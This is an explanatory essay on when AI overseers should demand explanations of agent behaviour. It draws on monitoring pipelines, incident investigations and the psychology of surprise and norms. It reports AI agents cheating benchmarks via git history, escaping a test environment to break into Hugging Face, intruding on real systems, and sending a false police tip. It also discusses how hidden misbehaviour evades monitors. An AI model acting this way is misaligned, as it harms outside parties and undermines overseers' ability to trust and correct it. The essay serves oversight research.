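# Which AI Behaviours Should Trigger a Demand for Explanation During Oversight

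## What a demand for explanation is and why overseers must choose

Overseeing AI systems means checking what they do, catching behaviour that their operators did not intend, and finding out what caused it. Much of the difficulty now comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web with little human involvement. Agents leave records of almost everything they do. People can read only a small fraction of those records, and nearly all of them show ordinary work, so overseers have to choose what to examine. A *demand for explanation* is an overseer's decision not to accept a behaviour until someone has found out why it happened. An organisation needs some rule, written or not, for when to make one.

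Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and partway through the task the agent runs `git log`, which lists past changes to a project, who made them and when. Should an overseer ask the agent why it ran that command?

Reading a project's git history is usually not suspicious. Programmers do it all the time to see how a piece of code got the way it is, and agents do the same. Superconductor, a software vendor, audited 339 coding-agent runs for cheating on benchmarks, which are standard tests that often reuse problems somebody has already solved. It found git commands in every run, most often `git log`, and classed 49 of the runs as contaminated. Jain points out in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an agent with access to the history can sometimes look up the answer on such a test instead of deriving it.

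An overseer who asked why at every git command in that audit would have questioned all 339 runs, including 290 that Superconductor did not count as contaminated, while one who never asked would have let 49 contaminated results through. To tell the two groups apart, an overseer also needs to know what the agent read, what it did next, and what the task was for. Reusing an existing fix, for example, is sensible on a real job but cheating on a test.

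### From log to closure

The agent's session leaves a *log* of the commands it ran, the output it got back and usually its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. A *monitor*, which is software and now often a language model itself, reads the log. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing the other's actions and reasoning text.

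Suppose the monitor picks out the `git log` command and raises a *flag*, which marks the behaviour as a candidate for review. A flag is not yet a demand for explanation, because nobody has asked anything and nothing is waiting on a reply. A human *reviewer* then looks at the flagged part of the log. The reviewer will usually see an agent getting oriented and dismiss the flag within a minute.

But suppose the code the agent then writes matches, line for line, a fix already in the history. The reviewer's team may have agreed beforehand that any such match on a test requires an explanation. That condition is the *trigger* for a demand for explanation. The reviewer makes the demand, which differs from curiosity because the test score does not count until somebody has met it.

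The next step is the *inquiry*, the work of finding out why the behaviour happened. If the inquiry produces an answer, somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, act on it if necessary, and close the case. Some closed cases are then made public. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how to track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. It released six reports with the framework on behaviour from the previous six months.

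Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control*, which aims to prevent failures before or while a system runs, from *oversight*, which detects and remedies failures or sets policy. They count anomaly detection as oversight because people do not watch continuously but receive an alert and can then step in. A demand for explanation is also mostly oversight, but it has an element of control whenever the overseer withholds something (a score, a code change, a permission) until the answer arrives.

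### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Detecting a behaviour does not explain it. In the `git log` case, the log records that the agent ran the command and when, but not why. The agent may have run it to learn the project's conventions, or because the project's own instructions said to read the history first. Neither reason calls for any action. It may also have been looking for a finished fix, which calls for sealing off the history during tests. If it did so because its training rewarded finished fixes however it obtained them, the training needs to change.

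Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much more serious example. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The transcripts show the intrusions, but part of the explanation lay outside the models. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A reviewer who knew only that a model had attacked a real company would know what happened but lack a fact needed to explain it.

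The overseer can most easily ask the model, which will produce an account of its behaviour in seconds, though whether to believe that account is a separate problem. The overseer can also read the reasoning trace, which the model wrote at the time rather than in reply to an accusation. The developers know things no transcript contains, such as what the training rewarded, what access the agent had, and who set up the environment. In the Anthropic case an outside partner had built all four evaluations, so the people to ask worked at a different company.

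The last resort, and often the best, is to test the system. An investigator can repeat the session with one thing changed, for instance with the history removed or with an explicit rule against copying from it, and see whether the behaviour changes. This is slow, but it can distinguish between explanations that fit the original transcript equally well. It is possible only if somebody kept enough of the original session to repeat it. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that auditing logs for past errors only works if the audit can establish what happened.

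### Auditing, monitoring and investigating

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is the fullest recent survey of this work. It divides oversight into three activities: developers *audit* a model for concerning behaviour before release, *monitor* it during operation, and *investigate* incidents afterwards.

Overseers can ask "why?" in any of these settings, but deciding whether to ask is harder in some than in others. After an incident, everyone agrees that someone must find out why it happened. An auditor has at least chosen the situations in which to watch the model. The decision is hardest in monitoring, as in the `git log` case, because overseers must pick what to ask about from a large, unsorted volume of behaviour, most of it harmless.

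The authors interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and academia, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless somebody intervenes, and they count more than twenty distinct ways this could happen. In a personal note posted with the executive summary, Taylor calls the present state "pretty decent", in that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. Undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. According to the summary, existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures, had developers used them.

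Two of the expert disagreements listed in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* affect what can serve as a trigger. Experts disagree about whether models will come to reason inside their internal states instead of in readable text, and about whether watching actions alone, backed by safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious outputs, would be enough to prevent harm. In the `git log` example, a reviewer may be able to tell from the agent's reasoning what it was trying to do. Without that text, the reviewer sees only a routine command that every agent in Superconductor's audit might plausibly have run for good reasons. Losing the reasoning text would therefore leave overseers with more ambiguous behaviours and more pressure to choose well among them.

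There is some evidence of movement in that direction. In December 2026 the institute published a follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), based on its testing of models before release. It reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The May report's practical advice includes keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the field's neglected areas, which is a concern because every inquiry depends on them.

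### How much there is to read

Anthropic's search for incidents like the four above gives a sense of the volume. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. After a fourth incident turned up outside that set, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass escalated 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

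The first pass discarded about 98 per cent of the material and still left around 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. Reading the escalated transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for more than 750 people. Anthropic also had the advantage of knowing which signs to look for, whereas an overseer watching for trouble in general has no such list.

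Routine monitoring is structured the same way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company uses on its internal traffic. The first stage is activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal computations. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, with a human response at the end. (OpenAI's "reviewer" is a model. Here it counts as part of the monitor, and "reviewer" always means a person.) Software therefore makes most of the choices about what deserves attention before anyone at the company sees a case.

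A developer can easily count the flags its monitor raised, but not the problems it missed, because nothing marks them. OpenAI looks for missed problems indirectly, by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing samples of current traffic, and having people try to defeat it. Each method gives some idea of what the monitor misses, but none gives a complete count.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that do AI research, uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a situation needs and the oversight people achieve. Automation increases the need for oversight because agents produce more work to check, but it also makes oversight easier because they produce far more extensive logs than a human colleague would. Someone still has to decide what to show a person from those logs. As *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes, a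 warning sign may drift over time, be scattered across several components, or appear only in the aggregate.

The running example uses invented figures. An organisation runs one million agent sessions a month, where a session is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Of these, 100 contain a serious problem. The *base rate*, the share of monitored sessions that contain a real problem, is therefore 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. People inside the organisation know that some sessions are probably bad, but not how many.

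If this organisation had ten full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month and spending ten minutes per session, they could read 9,600 sessions a month, just under one per cent of the total. If they picked those sessions at random, they would come across about one of the hundred serious problems in a typical month. They therefore need a monitor to select which sessions they read. Because harmless sessions outnumber serious ones by almost 10,000 to 1, even a modest rate of false alarms can bury the real cases.

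### Two ways to get it wrong

An overseer can demand explanations too often, because inquiries take labour and a full one can cost a great deal of money. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to do it. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. One model frequently adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. A hundred inquiries of that size a month would cost $40 million in AI usage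 alone, though few inquiries will be anywhere near that large.

A less obvious drawback of demanding too many explanations is that people stop listening. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its default mode, Codex had to get the user's approval for any action outside a restricted area. Many of those actions were mundane, and users got fed up and switched to a mode that enforced no limits and asked for no approval. OpenAI's remedy was to have a separate agent review such actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user in the default mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases, which left 3 for the user. A request for permission is not quite a demand for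 explanation, but both draw on the same limited human patience.

The opposite error is failing to ask, and the harm it does depends on which behaviour goes unexamined. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved homicide and sent a made-up tip through the police form on it. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the case on 9 October, lists it among behaviours with minimal real-world impact. That seems fair as a description of its effect on the homicide investigation, since Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and that the police never passed it on to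 investigators. The Philadelphia police nevertheless called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Failing to ask a question annoys nobody at the time, unlike asking a needless one. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, when staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the first scan had missed. For those seven months, the organisation whose systems the model had entered could not count on any warning from Anthropic. The missed questions also had consequences for Anthropic itself. After the police tip and the other cases it disclosed in October, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

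## How people pick out events that need explaining

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript often decides within a minute whether anything in it looks odd, relying on the same habits that lead people to ask why a friend is late or why the car won't start. Psychologists were studying these habits decades before there were AI agents to supervise, and their findings give some idea of what a human overseer will notice or miss without help.

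### Norms built after the event

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that when people ask why an event happened, they are often comparing it with a norm they formed only after it occurred. The event reminds them of similar events and prompts them to imagine how things could have gone differently. These memories and imagined alternatives make up the norm. Any expectations they already had also become part of it, but people can be surprised without having expected anything in particular.

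Suppose Marty, who loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings, does not cry at her funeral. Kahneman and Miller point out that someone who knows him may find this surprising even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else at the funeral is crying. Counting how often Marty cries, or how many mourners cried, would not show anything unusual. The observer is surprised because they have constructed an alternative in which Marty cries.

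An event is *abnormal*, in their sense, when alternatives to it come readily to mind. It is normal when it mostly calls up other events like itself. They also give a numerical version. Take one attribute, such as the size of a dog. The examples that come to mind make some sizes more available to a person's thinking than others, and the normality of any given size *x* is

normality(*x*) = availability of *x* ÷ availability of the most available size

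This gives a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the sizes must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls, but normality has no such limit. Someone who has known only small dogs and then meets several large ones can come to see large dogs as more normal without seeing small ones as less normal.

Abnormal and improbable are different things. People are surprised if the favourite in a tennis match loses the first set. They may be less surprised to hear that the favourite lost the first set and won the match, although that combination cannot be more probable than losing the first set alone. Similarly, the exact sequence of fifty commands in an agent's session is extremely improbable and has probably never occurred before, but a reviewer will see nothing strange in it because no particular alternative comes to mind.

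In 1982, Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested which alternatives to an event come to mind. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light and into his car. In one version, Mr Jones left work at his regular time but took an unusual route to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. Participants then completed the family's thought, "If only...". Both versions mentioned the time and the route, so participants could have changed either. Of the answers that mentioned one or the other, more than 80 per cent changed the unusual detail back to the usual one.

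In the second version, taking a different road home would have saved Mr Jones just as surely as leaving later, but few people thought of it. An investigator with the same habit would look first at whatever was unusual in a bad session, and might not examine the routine steps that contributed just as much.

### What a "why" question takes for granted

Kahneman and Miller used this account to explain how "why" questions work in conversation. Someone who asks "Why was John angry?" implies that it would have been normal for him not to be, while "Why was John not angry?" implies that anger would have been normal. "Why is John so normal?" suggests that he is unusually normal. On their view, the asker wants an explanation of the difference between what happened and some more normal alternative, the *contrast*.

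They support this by observing that people can reject a "why" question by replying "Why not?" This reply denies that the alternative was normal, and if the asker accepts it, nothing is left to explain. Few other questions can be rejected this way. For example, replying "When not?" to "When did John leave?" does not make the question pointless.

Suppose someone is surprised that Joan passed a maths exam and asks why she did. They might be told that her passing was only to be expected. Or they might learn a new fact, that she used the Brown textbook, which they already know is excellent. If they knew she used the textbook but not how good it is, they might instead be told how the book helped her pass. Kahneman and Miller think most successful answers work in one of these three ways. All three remove the surprise, though the first does so without explaining anything.

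The `git log` case fits this pattern. If a reviewer asks why an agent read the project's history, "Why not? Programmers do it all the time" is a fair reply for most of the sessions that Superconductor audited. But if the agent went on to copy a finished fix, the reviewer is asking why it read the history instead of working out the fix itself, and how often programmers read histories doesn't answer that question.

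People who leave the contrast unstated can easily misunderstand each other. Kahneman and Miller describe a 1981 study by Miller that asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession (it is respected, for instance), while the graduates more often mentioned themselves ("I like people"). The two groups had apparently interpreted the question differently, rather than having different beliefs about their motives. When Miller asked why they had chosen nursing rather than some other profession, most people in both groups talked about nursing, and when he asked why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not, both groups talked mainly about themselves.

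Hilton (1991) points out in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". An overseer who asks a developer why a model ran a certain command could therefore get a true but useless answer. The developer may explain why the model ran that command rather than a similar one, when the overseer wanted to know why it ran any command of that kind.

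### Choosing one cause out of many

Norms affect the answers people give as well as the questions they ask. A fire needs oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that the oxygen caused it. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré observed that saying so makes sense only if we have some reason to regard the oxygen's presence as abnormal. It would make sense in a sealed chamber from which engineers had tried to remove all the air.

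However, a cause need not be rare to count as an explanation. Kahneman and Miller noted that people often explained odd driving by saying that the driver was young, elderly or female, although all such drivers are common. People pictured a middle-aged man by default, and they seldom offered his age or sex as an explanation. What people treat as the default can evidently depend more on prejudice than on how common something is.

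Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned Hart and Honoré's idea into a psychological theory, the *abnormal conditions focus model*. Any event depends on many conditions without which it would not have happened. A train might not have crashed if it had been going more slowly, carrying a lighter load, or running on a rail that was not bent. According to the model, people compare the crash with the normal case and pick out what is different. If trains usually run at that speed with that load and do not crash, people call the bent rail "the" cause and treat the other conditions as background.

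They were arguing against a theory by the psychologist Harold Kelley, who proposed that people find causes much as a statistician does, by looking at what varies along with the effect. Kelley thought three kinds of information mattered: whether other people behave the same way (consensus), whether the person behaves this way towards other things (distinctiveness), and whether the person has done it before in the same situation (consistency).

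Hilton and Slugoski tested the two views with stories in which these three facts followed the same pattern but the events differed in how normal they were. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost every other partner, and he has almost always tripped over Linda in the past. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else who goes there buys something too, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something at this one. Each event happens almost regardless of the person, the partner or supermarket, and the occasion, so Kelley's three facts alone don't single out a cause.

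Their first experiment tested how informative people found each fact. In the dancing story, people thought they learned something about Linda from the fact that others tripped over her, and something about Ralph from the fact that he tripped over others. They did not think they learned anything about Sally or the supermarket from the matching facts in the shopping story. In the second experiment, these differences predicted which causes people chose. People attributed the tripping to something special about Ralph and something special about Linda. For Sally's shopping, they chose the option that there was nothing special about her, the supermarket or the occasion.

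Hilton later explained the result as arithmetic in which people fill in a missing number from their own knowledge. The dancing story gives three of the four possible combinations of dancer and partner. Ralph trips over Linda, Ralph trips over other partners, and other people trip over Linda, so each of those scores 1. The story leaves out how often other people trip over other partners. Readers know this happens sometimes, so Hilton scores it one half. Ralph's average is then 1, against 0.75 for everyone else, and Linda's average as a partner stands out by the same amount. In the supermarket story, readers know that most people buy something on most visits to most supermarkets, so the missing score is 1, all the averages are equal, and nothing is left to explain.

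A reviewer of AI systems also has to supply the missing score. Suppose the reviewer hears that an agent runs `git log` in nearly every session, that other agents do so on the same project, and that this agent does so on other projects. The reviewer will probably conclude that this is nothing special. If all three statements were true of deleting failing tests, an experienced reviewer would be alarmed, because they know that programmers don't normally do this. A new reviewer may not know what agents normally do, and so will guess.

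Cheng and Novick (1992) argue that covariation, rather than abnormality, separates causes from background. Covariation is how far a condition and the effect go together. The oxygen example doesn't distinguish the two theories, because oxygen is normal in houses and is also present whether or not a house burns down, so both treat it as background. Some later support for the abnormality view comes from *Attribution in conversational context*, a set of experiments on how people fit their explanations to what the person asking already knows.

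### What sets people asking

In these experiments, somebody else had already asked the question. *"Spontaneous" causal thinking* (Weiner, 1985) reviewed studies of when people look for causes without being asked. The studies coded written material, recorded people's thoughts during or after a task, or inferred a search for causes from other mental activity. The two triggers were unexpected events and failure to reach a goal.

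Failure and unexpectedness are hard to separate because people usually expect to succeed, so failure often surprises them. Kanazawa (1992), in *Outcome or expectancy?*, argued that earlier studies had not separated the two properly. In a more tightly controlled experiment with 44 participants, only unexpectedness had an independent effect on spontaneous causal thinking, and a second experiment with 100 participants supported the same conclusion. Weiner kept both conditions in a later restatement of his theory, writing that a search for causes is especially likely when outcomes are negative and unexpected.

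The disagreement matters in practice because, if Kanazawa is right, people will not spontaneously ask about bad outcomes they expected. A team that has got used to an agent breaking a certain rule would then stop wondering why, however much harm the behaviour caused.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) agree with Weiner about negative events, which they describe as especially likely to leave people with nagging "why" questions. Their main subject is blame, which they divide into steps that can feel like one. First a person notices that something has violated a norm, perhaps with a flash of bad feeling, but does not yet know why it happened or whether anyone is responsible. The person then finds an answer to the "why" question, and blame depends partly on that answer. The sequence from flag to inquiry is similar, since a reviewer who feels indignant at a transcript has noticed something but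 has not yet found out why it happened.

People also ask about some kinds of behaviour more than others. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) reports work with Joshua Knobe that started from three conditions for wondering why: a person has to be aware of the event, lack an explanation for it, and care enough to want one. Malle and Knobe predicted that people would wonder more about their own unintentional behaviour, because they generally think they know why they did something on purpose. With other people, they predicted more wondering about deliberate actions, because these reveal more about the person and have more social consequences.

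Malle and Knobe checked this against daily records of college students' thoughts and three twentieth-century novels. When people wondered about their own behaviour, it was unintentional in 73 per cent of cases. When they wondered about somebody else's, it was intentional in 67 per cent of cases and observable, rather than a thought or feeling, in 74 per cent.

An overseer is in the position of the observer in these studies. If people respond to machines as they do to other people, reviewers will ask more readily about an action that looks purposeful, such as opening a file of passwords, than about one that looks like a tic or a slip. That could be a mistake with AI systems, because an odd habit may be the visible effect of a fault in training. However, nobody in these studies was observing a machine, and people may not sort a model's behaviour into deliberate and accidental as they do with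 another person's.

The second of Malle's conditions, lacking an explanation, is the basis of a theory of surprise. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane (2015) propose that the feeling of surprise is a person's own estimate of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Margaret Thatcher's death surprised few people because she was old and in poor health. Michael Jackson's death was a shock because he was not very old and his dancing should have kept him fit. Foster and Keane suggest that people who had known about his injuries and use of medication would have been less surprised.

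Foster and Keane tested their theory that outcomes are more surprising when they are harder to explain in eight experiments, using different materials and measures. Partial explanations made outcomes less surprising, and tasks that demanded more explanatory work, such as finding several explanations instead of one, made them more surprising. Across the experiments, how hard an outcome was to explain best predicted how surprising people found it. Foster and Keane see their theory as closer to Kahneman and Miller's norm theory than to theories that equate surprise with low probability. But they focus on explaining what happened, while norm theory focuses on alternatives that did not happen.

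Relying on surprise to catch misbehaviour is risky because even a partial explanation lowers surprise, whether or not it is true. If an agent writes "checking the history for context" before it runs `git log`, the reviewer will feel less need to look for another explanation. Reviewers will notice the most puzzling behaviours but tend to miss those with a plausible innocent explanation, including those of a model that is deliberately hiding its misbehaviour.

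### What makes an explanation seem necessary

Surprise and failure are both features of the event. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, also looked at what people expect to gain from an answer. They took questions from a section of Reddit where users ask for simple explanations, such as why ice cubes crackle when you pour liquid on them.

Their first study tested whether feeling that something needs explaining is connected to what people do. Each of 72 American adults rated eight questions on a seven-point scale, from "definitely does not demand an explanation" to "definitely demands an explanation", and later chose three of the eight to have answered. With each extra point on the scale, the odds that a person would choose that question were about 20 per cent higher (a log-odds coefficient of 0.18), so the feeling does guide people's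 choices, but not very strongly.

In the second study, 74 people each rated ten new questions on need for explanation and eleven other qualities. Liquin and Lombrozo then repeated the study with 98 people and another set of questions. The coefficients below show how closely each of the main qualities, taken alone, was associated with the need for explanation. They are standardised, so 0.44 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the quality went with a rise of 0.44 standard deviations in the need for explanation.

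| Quality of the question or its answer | Second study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answering it takes special expertise | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| The answer would teach me something new | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| The answer is likely to be complex | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| The answer would be useful to me in future | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The fact is surprising | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| The fact is new to me | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The fact fits badly with my beliefs | 0.08 | 0.05 (not significant) |
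| I can easily imagine the fact being otherwise | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Surprise mattered, but several expectations about the answer mattered more. Whether the fact was good or bad news made almost no difference, which Liquin and Lombrozo later attributed partly to topics, such as crackling ice cubes, that involved no personal misfortune. They also found that needing an explanation differs slightly from being curious. Expertise and complexity predicted the need for explanation more strongly than they predicted curiosity, while expected learning and usefulness predicted curiosity more strongly. People seem to feel that an explanation is *called for* when they could not easily work it out for themselves.

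The last row of the table is at most weak evidence against norm theory, in which an event is abnormal when alternatives come readily to mind. The participants were asked to imagine a different world, whereas Kahneman and Miller were writing about alternatives that come to mind unprompted. Also, somebody had already thought each of these questions worth posting, so the set may have left out the dull facts that a good theory should rule out as not needing explanation.

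In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) measured curiosity about why something is so, in a project with 867 participants. They divided the possible triggers of this curiosity into two groups. *Backward-looking* triggers, such as surprise and novelty, depend on how a fact compares with what a person already believes. *Forward-looking* triggers are expectations about what an explanation would bring, such as learning something or being able to use it elsewhere.

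In the first study, with 195 people, the backward-looking triggers alone accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in curiosity. Adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51 per cent. The same addition raised the figure for which answers people chose to read only from 5 to 9 per cent. Part of the larger gain may come from people giving any question they liked high ratings on every measure.

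The second study, with 187 people, added questions that nobody would normally ask, such as "Why are dogs a type of canine?" The results were much the same. Expectations about learning accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in curiosity, expectations about using the answer elsewhere for 18 per cent, and backward-looking triggers for only 6 per cent, each taken alone.

The balance shifted when people looked at something new. In the last experiment, participants saw captioned pictures that strangers had posted online, along with questions from other users. One picture showed two dogs on a snowy hill, and a user had asked why only one of them was on a leash. In this experiment, the backward-looking triggers accounted for 23 per cent of the variation, expected learning for 19 per cent and wider usefulness for 6 per cent.

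A reviewer reading a transcript is more like someone looking at the two dogs than someone wondering about ice cubes, because the reviewer has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene in which one detail may not belong. Surprise may therefore matter more in oversight than most of these studies suggest. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were members of the public answering online surveys about everyday life and science. They had no responsibility for anything in the pictures, and none of them was supervising a machine. The studies also measured correlations, so they cannot show that any of these triggers causes people to ask.

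People are also poor judges of what they already understand. Liquin and Lombrozo cite a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants greatly overestimated how well they understood things like zippers and helicopters, then lowered their estimates after trying to explain them. Someone who wrongly believes they understand something will not feel surprised or sense a gap in their knowledge. A reviewer could make this mistake about a familiar agent, and might discover it only by trying to write down why the agent did what it did.

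### Salient alternatives or a bad fit

Two rows of the table correspond to rival philosophical theories of what makes an event need explaining. Grimm (2008) observes that the tides and Brownian motion seem to us to need explaining, although we can imagine beings who share many of our beliefs and are not puzzled by them. He proposes that we are puzzled by a salient contrast between what happened (the *fact*) and something that could have happened instead (the *foil*). A good explanation identifies what made the difference between them.

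Wong and Yudell replied in 2015 that an event needs explaining when it does not fit a person's "map", or general picture of how the world works. Liquin and Lombrozo describe Wong and Yudell's example of a colleague who wins the lottery exactly one day after a fortune cookie said he would. Although the odds against any particular winner are enormous, a win alone needs no explanation because somebody has to win. This win does need explaining, because on most people's map fortune cookies cannot predict anything.

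Ordinary coin tosses are a problem for Grimm's account, because when a coin lands heads, everyone can easily imagine tails, yet nobody asks why it landed heads. He could answer that the alternative has to be salient and not merely imaginable, but then he needs to say what makes it salient. One obvious answer is that our picture of the world led us to expect it, which would bring his account close to Wong and Yudell's. Their theory has trouble with Grimm's unpuzzled beings if those beings share all the relevant beliefs and still aren't puzzled. Wong and Yudell can reply that their theory describes when people *ought* to ask, and that these beings ought to be puzzled even if they are not.

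Neither theory has done well as a description of what people do. Ease of imagining an alternative did not reliably predict the need for explanation in 2018, or curiosity in the first two studies of 2020. Poor fit with a person's beliefs had a small effect in one 2018 sample and no significant effect in the other. In the 2020 studies, after controlling for the other triggers, people were slightly *less* curious about facts that fit poorly with their beliefs. Liquin and Lombrozo note that they measured each theory with a single survey question, and that the philosophical accounts may not have been meant as psychology.

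The map theory does have some indirect support. In the 2018 data, poor fit tended to accompany surprise and novelty, and surprise was a solid predictor throughout. Foster and Keane treat surprise as difficulty in explaining, which Liquin and Lombrozo consider closer to Wong and Yudell's theory than to simple improbability. People may register poor fit as surprise but not be good at reporting it when surveyed about their beliefs.

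The map theory is also more useful to overseers deciding when to ask for an explanation. An agent could have run a different command at almost every step, so a rule based on imaginable alternatives would pick out nearly everything. A rule based on whether an event fits the overseer's map is more selective, but its results depend on that map. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a reviewer who believed that Claude was in an offline simulation would have had reason to stop at a live public website in the transcript, but one who assumed that a realistic simulation would include imitation websites could have thought the same line fitted.

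## What "normal" means and what a model is compared with

An overseer has beliefs about how a model usually behaves and about how it ought to behave. A *statistical norm* describes what usually happens, and a *prescriptive norm* describes what should happen. The two often differ. If most drivers on a road go slightly over the limit, speeding there is usual but still illegal, and the minority who keep to the limit are doing nothing wrong. The word "normal" can refer to either norm, and people seldom say which they mean.

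### Average, ideal and normal

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether people distinguish between the two norms. They gave 92 people a list of 20 everyday quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a normal amount.

People estimated that the average person watches four hours of television a day, but they put the ideal at a little over two hours and the normal amount at about three. The normal amount was therefore lower than the average. Participants guessed that 35 per cent of students cheat on an exam, but the group asked for a normal figure said 16 per cent.

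Across the whole list, both the average and the ideal predicted what people called normal, with standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.33. The average alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96 per cent. The gain looks small partly because the quantities ranged from about five computer crashes a month to more than 2,000 calories a day, so even a rough idea of the average would predict most of the variation.

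The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. One exception was how late doctors run. People put the average at 18 minutes and the ideal at four, and called 18 normal. Three of the six exceptions turned up again when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with more people, so "normal" is probably not just a weighted mix of average and ideal. Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the results don't show how often the difference matters in ordinary life.

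The wording of the question also matters. In a second study, 101 people rated whether amounts were large or small, and the ideal amount only slightly affected the point at which they called an amount large (a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.97 for the average amount). A reviewer might therefore give a mostly statistical answer to "Is this a large number of skipped tests?" and a more moral one to "Is this normal?"

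These studies compared beliefs that people already held. In Study 4, Bear and Knobe controlled what people learned by using an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". Each of the 302 participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, along with a grade from A to F for how good that stagnar was for hunting. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others saw mostly long ones. The experimenters chose the best length at random for each person, and stagnars further from that length got lower grades. Participants then moved a slider to show either a normal stagnar or an average one.

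Both kinds of information changed what people considered normal, with coefficients of 0.23 for the average length and 0.32 for the ideal. This is evidence of cause because the experimenters had set both, although together they explained only 15 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Participants asked to show an *average* stagnar did not move it towards the ideal and, if anything, moved it slightly away (−0.17). When asked for the average, people can apparently leave value out of their judgement, at least roughly.

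### What happens to a reviewer who asks "is this normal?"

If reviewers think about agents in the same way, they will judge a behaviour less harshly as it becomes more common. Suppose agents start leaving bad news out of their reports. As the omission becomes more common, it will seem more normal, even if the rule against it hasn't changed and the reviewer hasn't decided that it is acceptable. Bear and Knobe cite research in which children, told that a group always eats orange berries, concluded that its members would be wrong to eat another kind. Adults drew that sort of conclusion much more weakly, if at all. A reviewer with only one question to answer has nowhere to record that a behaviour is both common and wrong.

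Dislike has the opposite effect. A reviewer who disapproves of a common behaviour may mark it "not normal", and a colleague may then think the behaviour is rare. The colleague will look for something unusual about that session when the cause is present in every session. The reviewer may know how common the behaviour is, as the people who showed an average stagnar suggest.

Reviewers who see the same figures can also disagree about what is normal. *The Average Isn't Normal* (Cowles and Knobe) describes a study by Wysocki in which people judged whether a political view was normal. Their answers depended partly on how common the view was and partly on whether they thought it good or bad.

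A language-model monitor may blend the two norms as well. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4, now an old model, for the average and ideal amounts of various things, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, that number was on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence, because many of the first numbers were close to three whatever the question, including 3.7 for calories a day. The ideal was usually lower than the average, so a tendency to give small numbers would produce much the same result.

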